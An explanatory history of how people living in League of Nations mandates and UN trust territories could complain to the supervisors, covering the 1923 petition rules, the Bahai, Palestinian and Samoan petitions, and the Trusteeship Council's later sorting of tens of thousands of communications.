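# Petitions, hearings and visiting missions in the League mandates and UN trust territories

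## Mandates, trust territories and the people they were held for

Between 1920 and 1994 two international organisations supervised governments that ruled other peoples' countries in trust. The first was the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War founded. Its trust arrangements were called mandates: a mandate was a territory that Germany or the Ottoman Empire had lost in the war and that another state now governed under League supervision. After 1945 the United Nations took over most of these territories and called them trust territories. In both systems one state, the trustee, made the laws and ran the administration, and it owed an account of its conduct to an international body, the supervisor. (The League's word for the trustee was "mandatory power"; the UN's was "administering authority".)

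The inhabitants could not vote the trustee out, but they could complain. Under the League they could complain in writing. Under the UN they could also ask to speak in person, and every few years they could meet a visiting mission, a small UN team that toured the territory.

### From annexation to a "sacred trust"

Colonial powers had made promises about the welfare of colonised peoples before the League mandates. In the Berlin Act of 1885, the powers with possessions in central Africa bound themselves to care for the "moral and material well-being" of the inhabitants, and the Brussels Act of 1890 added specific duties against the slave trade. P. M. Anker, the official who wrote the League of Nations' *The Mandates System* (1945), pointed out that under both treaties there was no higher authority to which anyone could take a claim that a power had broken its word.

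By the peace conference of 1919, the victors' armies already occupied the German colonies and the Arab provinces of the Ottoman Empire. Some of the victors wanted to annex what they held, although Allied statesmen had publicly supported a peace without annexations. The South African general Jan Smuts had published an alternative in December 1918, under which the League would hold ultimate authority over each territory and nominate a single state to govern on its behalf. Smuts did not want an international staff to govern directly, because he thought that such experiments had ended in "paralysis tempered by intrigue". He wanted the people affected to have a "right of appeal" to the League against any gross breach of the mandate. His plan covered only Eastern Europe and the Near East. He called the inhabitants of the German colonies "barbarians" who could not govern themselves, and President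 Wilson later extended the scheme to them.

Article 22 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, kept the scheme but left out the appeal. It declares that the well-being and development of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" form "a sacred trust of civilisation", and that the Covenant should contain "securities for the performance of this trust". The article itself provides little security. The trustee must send an annual report to the League Council, the body of member states that decided mandate matters, and a permanent commission must examine the reports and advise the Council. None of the article's nine paragraphs mentions petitions.

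The article also sorted the territories into three classes by their supposed stage of development. It provisionally recognised the communities in the Class A mandates, all in the Middle East, as independent nations that needed advice, and it required their wishes to be "a principal consideration" in the choice of trustee. It gave the peoples of Class B (mostly central and eastern Africa) and Class C (South West Africa and the Pacific islands) no such say, and it let the trustee run a Class C territory under the laws of the trustee's own country, as if the territory were part of it. The Supreme Council of the Allied Powers, not the League, chose the trustees when it shared out the territories in 1919 and 1920. The League Council then settled the terms.

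The League's dissolution raised the legal question of what a mandate had given the trustee. South Africa argued that its mandate over South West Africa, now Namibia, had lapsed along with the League. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in its advisory opinion *International Status of South-West Africa* (1950). The judges held that the mandate had transferred no sovereignty and existed in the interest of the inhabitants "and of humanity in general", and that if it had lapsed, so had South Africa's authority to govern. They found that South Africa's duties about how to govern and its duty to submit to supervision had both survived, so it still had to send reports and petitions, now to the UN. Companies that say they develop AI for the benefit of humanity make a similar promise, in that they hold power that the intended beneficiaries had no part in giving them.

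### What the UN Charter added

Article 76 of the United Nations Charter, in *Chapter XII*, sets out the aims of trusteeship. The trustee was to promote the inhabitants' political, economic, social and educational advancement and their "progressive development towards self-government or independence", with regard to their "freely expressed wishes". Another aim was respect for human rights without distinction of race, sex, language or religion. The League Covenant had been much vaguer about the goal of tutelage. The encyclopedia entry *The Trusteeship Council* notes that it did not require trustees to prepare the peoples in their charge for self-determination.

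Article 87 of the United Nations Charter, in Chapter XIII, lists the supervisory powers of the General Assembly and, under it, a new Trusteeship Council. They may consider the administering authority's reports, "accept petitions and examine them in consultation with the administering authority", and arrange periodic visits to the territories at times agreed with that authority. The League had also examined petitions, but under internal rules of procedure that its Council adopted in 1923. Article 87 put petitions into a treaty and introduced the visits.

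The wording has limits that mattered later. "May" gives the UN a power but guarantees petitioners nothing. The trustee has a role in both new channels, since the UN examines petitions in consultation with it and agrees the timing of visits with it. The inhabitants were also not a party to the terms on which they were governed. Under Article 79, the "states directly concerned", including the existing trustee, agreed those terms, and the UN approved them.

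Most colonies did not receive the detailed supervision that the United Nations gave the eleven trust territories and their twenty million inhabitants. *Chapter XI* of the United Nations Charter repeats the phrase "sacred trust" and applies it to every territory without full self-government. But *A Voice From Africa* (1953), a United Nations pamphlet for general readers, described the organisation's functions in the other territories, with some 150 million people, as limited.

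### The territories and their trustees

| Territory | Trustee under the League (class of mandate) | Trustee under the UN |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | United Kingdom (A) | None: independent in 1932 |
| Palestine and Transjordan | United Kingdom (A) | None |
| Syria and Lebanon | France (A) | None |
| Cameroons, in two parts | United Kingdom and France (B) | United Kingdom and France |
| Togoland, in two parts | United Kingdom and France (B) | United Kingdom and France |
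| Tanganyika | United Kingdom (B) | United Kingdom |
| Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium (B) | Belgium |
| South West Africa | South Africa (C) | None: South Africa refused |
| Western Samoa | New Zealand (C) | New Zealand |
| Nauru | British Empire, with Australia administering (C) | Australia, also for New Zealand and the United Kingdom |
| New Guinea | Australia (C) | Australia |
| Pacific islands north of the equator | Japan (C) | United States |
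| Somaliland | None: an Italian colony | Italy |

The populations of the trust territories differed enormously. In the early 1950s Tanganyika had nearly eight million people and Nauru had 3,244. Unlike the others, the American-run Pacific islands were a "strategic area", for which the Security Council rather than the General Assembly had final responsibility. According to the United Nations' *International Trusteeship System*, all eleven territories became independent or joined an independent neighbour. Palau, the last of the Pacific islands under trusteeship, became independent in 1994, and the Trusteeship Council suspended its work on 1 November that year.

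### Two kinds of supervisor

In practice, a committee of experts, the Permanent Mandates Commission, supervised the mandates for the League. The League Council appointed its members for their personal competence and excluded anyone whose post depended directly on a government. This rule barred serving colonial officials but allowed university professors. The Commission began with nine members and gained a tenth seat in 1927 for a German. Most members had to come from states that held no mandate.

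The Permanent Mandates Commission met in Geneva for thirty-seven sessions between 1921 and 1939. At each session, the members worked through the trustees' annual reports and questioned a representative of the trustee, sometimes the governor of the territory himself. The representative then withdrew while the members drafted their observations, to which he could attach comments. The League published the reports and the minutes, which run to about 8,000 pages. The inquiry was broad because the League Council had decided in 1920 that supervision covered the whole administration of a territory and whether it served the inhabitants, not only whether the trustee had kept within its powers.

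But the Commission could only advise, and it could not send recommendations directly to a trustee. The League Council did so, usually by adopting the Commission's conclusions and asking the trustee to act on them.

The nationality rule gave the Commission only limited independence, because a state without mandates could still have colonies. The Toynbee Prize Foundation's *Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood* (2015), an interview with the historian Susan Pedersen, describes the Commission as staffed mostly by white men from imperialist powers. Pedersen could name only one member who saw the mandates as a path to self-government, the Spaniard Leopoldo Palacios, and possibly a second, the Briton William Ormsby-Gore. The Commission described its task as "supervision and co-operation" and admitted that doing both at once could cause real difficulties.

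The Trusteeship Council was made up of governments. Every UN member that ran a trust territory had a seat, as did the permanent members of the Security Council that ran none, and the General Assembly elected enough other states that half the Council's members ran trust territories and half did not. In January 1954 the members that ran them were Australia, Belgium, France, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the other members were China, El Salvador, Haiti, India, Syria and the Soviet Union. Each had one vote, a simple majority decided, and there was no veto. Italy, which ran Somaliland but had not yet joined the UN, took part without a vote. If the Council split six to six, it had to find a compromise or make no decision.

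On paper, this was a step back in one respect. The UN's trustees held half the votes on the Trusteeship Council, while the League's had to leave the room when the Commission drafted its criticism. The General Assembly partly made up for this. Trustees were a small minority there, though final decisions on trusteeship needed two-thirds of the votes. The Assembly's Fourth Committee also debated the Council's work every year and heard petitioners itself, whereas the League Assembly had only a general moral influence over mandates.

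Accounts differ on whether this supervision improved life in the territories. The League's last secretary-general, Sean Lester, wrote in his preface to Anker's study that the system had in general secured the principles of the Covenant, though he was assessing his own organisation. Pedersen, who spent ten years on the archives of the League and of several trustees, concluded that mandates were not as a rule governed better than colonies, or even differently. In her account, aspects of colonial government instead became a matter of international argument, which affected how legitimate empire looked. If she is right, a complaint could influence debate in Geneva or New York without changing anything in the petitioner's village.

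### What a petition was

A petition was a complaint or request sent to the supervisor, and it could be about almost anything. The UN pamphlet mentions a schoolboy in Togoland who hoped to see trains run through his village, a man in the Cameroons who wanted a wooden leg, donkey-cart drivers in Mogadishu who objected to their taxes, and the leaders of Western Samoa, who asked for self-government.

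A petition differed from a lawsuit in that no judge heard it and no binding judgment followed. The people living under a mandate could not sue, because the League's system reserved lawsuits for states. Any League member could take a trustee to the Permanent Court of International Justice over the meaning or application of a mandate.

Someone who lost a land case in the trustee's courts also could not expect to appeal it by petition. The Mandates Commission refused petitions that challenged a properly made court decision or raised a dispute the courts could hear. The UN normally did the same, according to *Article 87*, its official record of practice under that article.

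A petition also differed from a vote because it decided nothing, however many people signed it. Some territories did vote on their future, but separately and under separate rules. In a 1975 referendum, for example, the Northern Mariana Islands chose to become a commonwealth of the United States.

An admissible petition, meaning one that met the rules for examination, could put a grievance on record and oblige somebody to look at it. The League of Nations study gives petitions two purposes: to let people state grievances and secure redress, and to supply the Commission with information. A petition could inform the Commission even when it brought no redress. The United Nations pamphlet calls petitions "grist for the mill of international supervision" and concedes that what petitioners asked for and what they received were often very far apart.

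### Five questions for any channel of complaint

A complaint can fail at several points between the person who makes it and the government that has to act on it. Asking the same five questions identifies these points, whether the complaint is made in a letter, at a hearing or during a visit.

1. Does the complaint reach someone the trustee does not control? This depends partly on the route, since the League made inhabitants send their petitions through the very government they were complaining about, while the UN took them directly. It also depends on who is at the other end. A council on which trustees hold half the votes is not under any one trustee's control, but neither is it wholly independent of them as a group.

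2. Who may complain? A channel may be open to anyone, or only to people whom the supervisor recognises as affected or as entitled to speak for others. Narrow rules keep out cranks and outside agitators. They can also keep out the exile or the political party with the best-documented case.

3. Can the supervisor find facts for itself? The main source for both supervisors was the trustee's annual report, which the UN pamphlet admitted was "necessarily" the trustee's own view of its conduct. A supervisor with nothing to set against that report except a petition has one party's word against the other's.

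4. Can the supervisor make the trustee change anything? In law the answer was mostly no. The UN's own description of its power in the trust territories was "to supervise, not to govern", with no more force behind it than organised public opinion. How far opinion was enough is a question about particular cases.

5. Is complaining safe? Article 22 contains no protection for people who complain, and neither does Article 76 or Article 87. Yet the trustee held full powers of legislation, administration and jurisdiction, so a petitioner went on living under the officials and courts of the government named in the petition. One rule bore directly on the danger: the League refused anonymous petitions, and the UN accepted them.

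## Petitions under the League: complaints sent through the government complained of

The League Council set its rules for petitions on 31 January 1923, when it adopted, with slight changes, a report by its Italian member, Salandra. *The Right of Petition* (1950), a study the UN Secretary-General prepared for the Commission on Human Rights, gives the text of the five rules. Inhabitants of a mandate had to send their petitions through the government that administered it, while anyone else could write directly to the League in Geneva.

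### The rules of 1923

An inhabitant with a grievance addressed a petition to the League but gave it to the trustee's government. That government could attach any comments it wished before sending the petition to the Secretariat, the League's permanent staff. The rules gave the government no power to reject a petition but set no deadline for forwarding one. If an inhabitant wrote directly to the Secretariat, the Secretariat returned the petition and asked the inhabitant to resubmit it through the trustee.

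Petitions from outsiders, such as a campaigning society in London, went to the chairman of the Mandates Commission. He could dismiss a petition as "obviously trivial" because of its contents, or because its author lacked authority or impartiality, and in that case he only reported on it to his colleagues. He sent the rest to the trustee, which had up to six months to comment.

Every petition then waited for the Commission's next session. From 1925 the Commission normally met twice a year. One member, the rapporteur, studied the petition and the trustee's comments and proposed an answer. The members could question the trustee's representative, who was already there for the annual report, but they could not officially question the petitioner. After a discussion they adopted their conclusions and decided which petitions to pass to the Council and to the League's member states. They could recommend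 that the League's library keep a publicly available copy of any petition they did not print with their minutes.

Trustees did not always make good use of their right to comment. When Britain forwarded a long petition from Palestinian Arabs in 1924, it said in its covering letter only that it was not responsible for the contents. In December 1925 the Swedish member of the Council, Östen Undén, argued in his report, the League of Nations' *Permanent Mandates Commission, 7th Session* (1925), that a trustee should say on each important point whether it agreed with the petitioners. He thought a clear reply would help both the trustee and the Commission.

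Undén's report also contains the resolution that ended the Council's work on that session's petitions. The Council approved the Commission's conclusions and instructed the Secretary-General to inform both the petitioner and the trustee. The Commission's reply therefore went directly to the petitioner, although the complaint had reached Geneva through the trustee.

### Grounds for refusing to examine a petition

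By the end of 1925 the Mandates Commission had four main grounds for treating a petition as inadmissible:

- the complaint conflicted with the Covenant or with the mandate;
- the petition was anonymous;
- it covered the same ground as a recent petition and added nothing important;
- it raised a matter for the courts or challenged their judgment.

The Commission wrote the first three in October 1925 for petitions from outsiders and then applied them by analogy to petitions from inhabitants. It told petitioners why it had refused their petitions.

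Because inhabitants could not petition anonymously and had to hand their petitions to the trustee, the trustee learned the name of everyone who complained. A less drastic rule was possible. Bismarck, who presided over the Congress of Berlin in 1878, left an important anonymous petition off the list he gave the delegates but let any delegate read it.

The rule about courts had exceptions from the start. In July 1925 the Commission said it could still consider an act of the trustee for which the petitioner had no judicial remedy. It could also consider whether a law was compatible with the mandate, even if the courts had applied that law correctly, and whether the trustee had failed to pass a law that the mandate called for.

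In 1928 it went further, in a case from Iraq recorded at length in the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Fourteenth Session* (1928). The Bahais, a small religious minority, had lost some houses in Baghdad where the founder of their faith once lived. Members of the much larger Shia community had sued for the houses, and while the case was still undecided, King Feisal personally ordered the Bahais evicted. The Court of Appeal later ruled against the Bahais by four votes to one, with its British president dissenting. On its face, their petition was an appeal from a final judgment and therefore inadmissible.

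The Belgian rapporteur, Pierre Orts, replied that the rule assumed a court free of "partiality, servility and sectarianism". Britain, the trustee, had itself told the Commission that the king's order was illegal and the judgment contrary to law. Orts therefore found the petition admissible. The Commission agreed that the petitioners had suffered a denial of justice and recommended that the Council ask Britain to press Iraq for immediate redress.

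The decision helped the Bahais because Britain, the mandatory power, supported them. Orts called Britain's comments "decisive". Petitioners whose mandatory power defended the court would have had to prove the court's bias themselves, in writing and without a hearing.

### Petitions against the Palestine mandate

The rule against complaints that conflicted with the mandate raised a more basic problem in Palestine, where the Arab majority rejected one of the mandate's two purposes. Other mandates were meant only to put the general principles of Article 22 into effect, as the Commission explained in the League of Nations' *Report on the Work of the Fifth (Extraordinary) Session of the Commission* (1924). In Palestine, the Council had added a second purpose by writing into the mandate the Balfour Declaration of 1917, which committed Britain to supporting a national home for the Jewish people.

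The Palestine Arab Executive sent the petition that Britain forwarded without comment in 1924. *What the Permanent Mandates Commission Recommended to the League Council*, published by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA), a news service, gives the Commission's answer. The Commission divided the complaints into two groups. Some alleged facts that would amount to abuses by the administration if true. The British High Commissioner, Sir Herbert Samuel, had disputed some of these facts and explained others, and after hearing him the Commission saw no need for action. It offered to consider a new petition on any specific point. The other complaints were against the terms of the mandate, and the Commission said it was "not competent to discuss the matter".

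The Commission saw its job as advising the Council on the observance of the mandates, not on their contents. Arab petitioners could argue that the Palestine mandate itself broke the Covenant, because Article 22 had provisionally recognised the Class A communities as independent nations. But the Commission would examine only whether Britain was following the mandate, so the only body left to consider this argument was the Council, which had approved the mandate's terms.

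The trustee also had another chance to reply after the Commission had finished. In December 1924 the Palestine Government sent the members of the Council a rebuttal of the Arab petition. JTA (1924) described the rebuttal as proof that the petition was full of misstatements, and thought it had influenced the Council's decision to ignore the complaints. The agency was not a neutral observer of this dispute, but its account does show that the rebuttal reached the Council.

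The Commission did pass on part of what it had learned. In its 1924 report, it told the Council that Arabs and Zionists were both complaining, each relying on one of the mandate's two purposes. It called immigration perhaps "the dominant issue" in Palestine and worried that the number of immigrants had not always matched what the economy could absorb. It also asked Britain for fuller figures.

In June 1927 the Arab Executive sent Geneva a memorandum that quoted the Commission's 1924 report, according to JTA's *Arab Executive Repeats Its Opposition to Government Policy in Palestine* (1927). The Executive credited the Commission with insisting, as a fundamental principle, that economic considerations should primarily determine immigration policy. But the Commission had written that this would be the right policy if Britain had to consider only the interests of the population, and had added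 that Britain had a second duty under this mandate. The petitioners left out the condition, which was what they objected to.

Natasha Wheatley's *Mandatory interpretation* (2015) studies this kind of argument, in which Arab and Jewish petitioners contested the meaning of the League's legal texts. She observes that the mandate's text denied the Arabs all political rights. The wording of the Balfour Declaration, which the mandate adopted, supports her. It protects the "civil and religious rights" of Palestine's non-Jewish communities and mentions political status only for Jews in other countries.

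The same admissibility rule applied to both sides, but it therefore excluded far more of what the Arabs wanted to say. Article 6 of the mandate required the administration to facilitate Jewish immigration. A Zionist who wanted more immigration could cite it and present the complaint as a request to carry out the mandate properly, whereas an Arab who wanted immigration to stop was asking for a change in the mandate's terms.

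Even an Arab request with some support in the mandate could fail. Article 2 provided for the development of self-governing institutions, and on 20 June 1928 the Palestine Arab Congress asked for a democratic parliament. JTA's *Find Arab Demand for Parliamentary Government Against Mandate* reports that Britain declined to comment because it had already discussed self-government in its annual report. The Commission's Swiss rapporteur, William Rappard, argued that the Commission should not recommend any particular form of government, since that choice belonged to the trustee. He added that full democracy would end the trustee's powers and so breach the mandate. His colleagues cut the last point as superfluous but adopted the rest.

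At the same session the Commission refused to consider telegrams against the Balfour Declaration from Arab communities in Paris and Santiago de Chile, because the telegrams attacked the terms of the mandate. JTA's *Arabs Ask Cancelling of Mandate* reports that a delegation under Emir Shekib Arslan later asked the League to cancel the mandate, and that other petitioners wanted a ban on Jewish immigration and on land sales to Jews.

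### The League's case for the filter

Members of both the Mandates Commission and the Council often criticised the rule that inhabitants had to petition through the trustee, but the Council kept it. The League of Nations study of 1945 defends the rule by citing the "peculiarly delicate position" of the trustees, whose authority the League did not want to lessen, and the need to discourage slander. Another argument for the rule is fairness, since a government accused of wrongdoing should be able to answer.

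To be fair, the League had to show petitions to the trustee, but it could have done so without having the trustee deliver them. When an outsider complained, the chairman received the petition first and then asked the trustee to comment. The League's separate system for protecting minorities in Europe worked in much the same way. Members of a minority wrote to the Secretary-General, who checked that the petition met certain formal conditions and then sent it to the government concerned.

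The mandates procedure also favored the mandatory power, which could answer a petition in writing and have its representative answer questions in person. The 1923 rules gave the petitioner no opportunity to respond to these answers before the Commission reached its conclusions. In 1924 the Commission proposed to send the Palestinian petitioners the minutes with Samuel's replies, but it had already accepted what he said.

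The concern about authority had more substance. In 1928 the Commission was told that unrest in Samoa would probably continue until the League had ruled on the petitions from there. If so, a pending complaint could make a territory harder to govern. But that was a reason to decide petitions quickly, and sending them through the trustee added a step. The trustee also held its authority on conditions, and if a petition proved that it had broken them, protecting its authority would have meant protecting the breach. The League let minorities in Poland complain without going through the Polish government, even though Poland, as a sovereign state, had a stronger claim to its own authority than any trustee had.

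Sending petitions through the trustee did not filter out false accusations, because the trustee had to forward whatever inhabitants gave it. The requirement may have deterred some people from making false accusations, but it could just as easily have deterred people with true ones. The rule against anonymity and the chairman's sorting of outsiders' petitions did more to keep out malicious complaints. But the chairman's test of "disinterestedness" was a poor guide to the truth, because people whom a government has harmed usually have an interest in the outcome, as do the friends and lawyers who help them.

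### Did trustees delay or withhold petitions?

Some petitions took a long time to arrive. The League of Nations minutes for October and November 1928 give the dates of several petitions and of the trustee's comments on them:

| Petitioner and subject | Trustee | Date of petition | Date of trustee's comments | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zionist Organisation, on an incident at the Wailing Wall | United Kingdom | 12 October 1928 | 29 October 1928 | 17 days |
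| Palestine Arab Congress, on a parliament | United Kingdom | 20 June 1928 | 24 July 1928 | 34 days |
| Bahais of Baghdad, on their houses | United Kingdom | 11 September 1928 | 17 October 1928 | 36 days |
| B. S. Nicolas, on Iraqi nationality | United Kingdom | 3 January 1928 | 26 July 1928 | Nearly 7 months |
| Shekib Arslan and Riad el Soulh, on Syria and Lebanon | France | 8 March 1928 | 19 October 1928 | Over 7 months |
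| Kaoko Land- und Minengesellschaft, on its claims in South West Africa | South Africa | 5 March 1926 | 4 July 1928 | 28 months |

The intervals of about seven months do not prove that Britain or France broke a rule, because the six-month limit applied only to petitions from outsiders and ran from the League's request for comments, not from the date on the petition.

South Africa's delay is much harder to explain. The Kaoko company wanted the League to consider its claims to land in South West Africa. South Africa sent the petition on, with its comments, more than two years after the company had written it. The rapporteur, Leopoldo Palacios, then proposed telling the company that its claim was outside the Commission's competence, whatever the merits. By then the company had waited more than two and a half years for an answer. In response to the petition, Palacios also wanted the Council to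 ask South Africa to explain what it had said about former German estates in the territory.

Undén complained in 1925 that most trustees were also late with their annual reports and that the problem was getting worse. The Commission could tell when a report was late because it knew one was due, but it had no warning of a petition that was still in a government office.

It is hard to know how often trustees withheld petitions, because a petition that never left the territory would normally leave no record in Geneva. An inhabitant could send a second copy straight to the Secretariat, which would return it, but the League would then know that the petition existed. This worked only if the petitioner knew the rules and had a safe way to send mail abroad.

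A government could also discourage people from petitioning. On 8 June 1928 the Anti-Slavery and Aborigines Protection Society, a British campaigning organisation, wrote to the Commission about an official circular in Samoa. The society had not confirmed that its copy was authentic. If it was, the society said, one article misled Samoans about their right to petition and would effectively take that right away. The society asked the Commission to make sure that Samoans received an explanation they could understand.

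### The Samoan petitions of 1927 and 1928

Many Samoans distrusted New Zealand's administration before the petitions of these years. An influenza epidemic in late 1918 had killed about 8,000 people in eight weeks, and many Samoans blamed the New Zealand military for mishandling it. A new conflict developed in 1926 and 1927 under the Administrator, Sir George Richardson. Samoans objected to taxes and to the deportation of critics without trial, while some European residents objected to the prohibition of alcohol and to official control of the trade in copra, dried coconut used to make oil. Richardson's administration deported Olaf Nelson, a leading Samoan-born opponent, for five years.

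The Sun (Auckland)'s *Knock for Nelson* (1928) reported that four petitions about this conflict were before the Mandates Commission when it met in June 1928. Two came from outside the territory and predated New Zealand's own inquiry. Newton Rowe, a critic of the administration living in London, wrote one, and the Anti-Slavery Society wrote the other, about the deportation of chiefs. A group of Samoans petitioned in March 1928 through the law firm Findlay, Hoggard, Cousins and Wright. Nelson petitioned in April about the administration in general and his treatment in particular.

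In *Samoa Under the Sailing Gods*, Newton Rowe explains that when he wrote his petition to the League, dated 1 June 1927, he expected New Zealand to appoint a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry. He therefore filled the petition with scandals that witnesses could prove, so that the inquiry would have to look into them. New Zealand did appoint a Royal Commission, which spent six weeks in Samoa, though Rowe's account does not show that his petition caused the appointment.

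According to Nelson's *Samoa at Geneva* (1928), 7,982 of the territory's roughly 8,500 male taxpayers, almost 94 per cent, signed the Samoans' petition. Nelson held a power of attorney to represent the signatories. New Zealand did not delay the petition for long. The Secretary-General received it by 25 May, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Samoan Petition* (1928), in time for the session that opened on 12 June.

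Nelson travelled to Geneva and gave every member of the Commission a written commentary on what he considered false statements by New Zealand's representative, Sir James Parr. The Commission would not hear him, though it heard both Parr and Richardson, the former Administrator whose conduct the complaints concerned.

The Commission rejected all four petitions. In its report to the Council, reproduced in Rowe's book, it found that "none of the charges of any importance" had any proof and that nothing in the petitions showed a breach of the mandate. The members believed that the administration had tried hard to improve health, education, farming and trade. They condemned Nelson and his associates for acting out of "personal ambition and interests" and for misleading "an impressionable people" who had shown no worrying discontent before.

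The Commission also made some criticisms of New Zealand. It thought that Richardson had been patient but had perhaps not always shown enough "psychological insight". It regretted that he had lacked the means to enforce the law, and said that his government's uncertain attitude had made his position more difficult. These criticisms implied a need for firmer government, which was not what the petitioners had asked for. The Commission noted that New Zealand alone was responsible for law and order and hoped that it would restore peace by a policy "both firm and liberal".

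Rowe was one of the losing petitioners, so his version needs checking, but his text of the findings is well supported. The closing passage in the Manawatu Herald's *Mr. Nelson and Samoa* (August 1928) is the same apart from a missing adjective. The Commission's minutes also record the same verdict on the petition of the 7,982 Samoans and on the Anti-Slavery Society's.

Rowe's account of the closed meetings is less certain. He writes that Lord Lugard, the British member, failed to persuade his colleagues to refuse Nelson private interviews, but the Sun (Auckland) had reported from Geneva that the members agreed not to see him.

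The Mandates Commission took some care over its findings. It spent several sittings on Samoa and had the full evidence of the Royal Commission, which had questioned people in Samoa, as the League could not. But New Zealand had appointed the Royal Commission, and only New Zealand's officials could explain the evidence to the Mandates Commission in person. The Mandates Commission's members called the inquiry impartial, but they could test this only against written objections from people whose motives they distrusted.

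The Commission was also quick to explain away the scale of the protest. A petition from nearly every male taxpayer could reflect Nelson's skill as an agitator or a government that was unpopular for good reasons. The published findings give only Nelson's propaganda as the explanation and do not mention the number of signatures. They also omit the deportations, which were the subject of the Anti-Slavery Society's petition and a central part of Nelson's. The Commission referred readers to its minutes for the details.

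The Council confirmed the findings. Nelson then wrote to the League to express his "grave disappointment" and complained that the Commission had condemned his character while he was in Geneva asking for a chance to defend it.

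## Petitions under the United Nations: direct access and the sorting of complaints

The United Nations dropped the League's rule that inhabitants had to petition through the trustee. The *Rules of Procedure for the Trusteeship Council*, which the Council approved on 23 April 1947, allowed anyone to write directly to the Secretary-General.

### The first rules

Rules 76 to 93 governed petitions. A petition could be a letter, a telegram, a memorandum or any other document, as long as it concerned a trust territory or the working of the trusteeship system. It did not need a signature. Outsiders had the same right to petition as inhabitants, and they used it. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Petition Concerning Trust Territories in General* (1954), for example, contains a draft resolution on a petition from the International League for the Rights of Man, a private organisation.

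Petitioners could still go through the trustee, which had to pass petitions on promptly and could attach its comments or send them later. There was no fixed deadline for passing petitions on, but petitioners who feared delay could now bypass the trustee.

The Secretary-General had to circulate every written petition to all Council members, except petitions about strategic areas, for which the Charter made separate arrangements. A complaint about Australian officials in New Guinea therefore reached the Iraqi delegate in full, even if Australia thought it did not merit attention.

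The League's restriction on complaints about court cases survived, and so did its exception for laws that conflicted with the terms of the trust.

The 1947 rules said much less about how the Trusteeship Council would examine a petition once it arrived. At the start of a session the Council could appoint a temporary committee, with half its members from states that ran trust territories, but this committee could make "no appraisal of the substance". The trustee did not have to respond to a petition. If it wanted the Council to see its observations, it was supposed to send them fourteen days before the session where possible. Another proposal put to the Council in 1947 would have had committees of three, including the representative of the trustee concerned, study petitions and recommend decisions.

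The sorting of petitions began within months. In November 1947, the President of the Trusteeship Council arranged for a temporary committee of four to hear the Secretariat's reasons for how it had classified them (UN Trusteeship Council, *Fourth Meeting*, 1947).

### From a letter to a resolution

Nine years later the procedure was much more elaborate. *Rules of Procedure of the Trusteeship Council* (1956) separated two main classes of petition. A specific petition made a request or complaint that the petitioner wanted the Council to act on. A general petition raised a broad problem on which the Council had already taken a decision or made a recommendation, such as the demand for independence in a territory whose future the Council was already debating.

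Specific petitions went through what the UN called the "established procedure", a full examination of each petition:

1. The Secretary-General circulated the petition. If it was very long, he sent out a summary first and kept the original available.
2. The trustee had three months from the day it received the petition to send "complete and precise written observations".
3. The petition normally went on the agenda of the next regular session, provided that the trustee had received it at least two months before.
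4. The Standing Committee on Petitions studied the petition and the observations. It could put questions to the trustee's special representative, usually someone with knowledge of the territory, and ask the Secretariat to carry out studies.
5. The committee drafted a resolution, and the Council voted on it.
6. The Secretary-General told the petitioner and the trustee what the Council had done and sent both of them the records of the public meetings on the petition.

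The duty to send observations was an improvement for petitioners, since under the 1947 rules a trustee could stay silent. But the time limits were poorly matched. A petition qualified for the agenda if it reached the trustee two months before a session, while the trustee had until a month after the opening day to reply. The Council held two regular sessions a year, so a trustee that used all its time could delay a petition by several months without breaking any rule.

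General petitions followed a shorter procedure. The Secretary-General circulated them, and the Council considered them when it discussed the territory's annual report, without adopting a separate resolution on each. Anonymous petitions were normally handled the same way. The Standing Committee could move a general or anonymous petition into the full procedure, and if the committee declined to do so, the Council could overrule it.

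This limited the value of anonymity. Someone afraid to sign could now tell the Council about a corrupt official, which the League would not have allowed, but could not count on the complaint being examined separately. Direct access made it harder for a trustee to stop a complaint, but petitioners who wanted an individual answer had to give a name, and the trustee then received the petition with the name on it.

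The Standing Committee had six members, three from states that ran trust territories and three from states that did not. Under the Council's voting rules, which also applied to its committees, a proposal failed if the vote on it tied twice. Either group of three could therefore block any recommendation by voting together.

A trustee could also sit on the Standing Committee while it examined complaints about that trustee. Under the rules, the Council's President was expected to consider leaving the chair when the Council discussed a territory his own country ran, but the rule on the committee had no similar provision for its members. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Petitions Circulated Under Rule 85, Paragraph 2* (1958) lists the committee's members that February as China, France, India, Italy, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. Most of the backlog at the time concerned French Cameroons.

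### 33,000 communications from French Cameroons

The full procedure could work only if there were few enough petitions for six delegates to read. In early 1956 UN headquarters in New York held more than 33,000 communications from French Cameroons, which had arrived mainly in large packages. Most were addressed to the visiting mission of 1955, which had refused some and found the rest too numerous to read individually.

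The Secretary-General asked the Council what to do with the communications, and the Council appointed the representatives of Australia and India to study them. According to the United Nations record of practice for these years, the Council decided to take those about general problems into account when it next examined conditions in the territory. In response to those about certain incidents of April and May 1955, it reaffirmed an earlier resolution on similar petitions.

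That left 629 communications with specific, personal complaints. The Council treated 123 of them as "manifestly inconsequential" and applied the full procedure to the other 506, about 1.5 per cent of everything in the packages.

When the Council opened its next session in March 1957, it learned that about 4,500 more communications had arrived since the beginning of January. The table shows how the numbers changed, according to United Nations records for the years up to 1959 and for those that followed.

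| Period | Sessions of the Council | Petitions under the full procedure | General or anonymous petitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 to 1956 | 1 to 18 | 2,624 | 416 |
| March 1957 to August 1959 | 19 to 24 | 1,332 | 11,860 |
| 1960 to 1966 | 25 to 33 | 536 | 2,292 |

By the end of its twenty-fourth session, in August 1959, the Council had dealt with 3,956 petitions under the full procedure and 12,276 that were general or anonymous. About six in seven of the petitions it counted received the full procedure until 1956, but only one in ten did between 1957 and 1959.

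The table understates how much people wrote. It cannot include all of the 33,000 communications from French Cameroons, because its figures for the whole period add up to only about 19,000. It also leaves out most of the more than 200,000 messages that people in the two Togolands gave to another visiting mission in 1955.

### The Committee on Classification

At its March 1957 session the Council asked Belgium, Guatemala, Haiti and Italy to review how it handled petitions. Their fourteen-page paper, the UN Trusteeship Council's *Report of the Committee on Procedures regarding petitions* (1957), is dated 10 June. On 8 July the Council created a two-member Committee on Classification of Communications. It set the committee up as a temporary measure for one year but kept renewing it.

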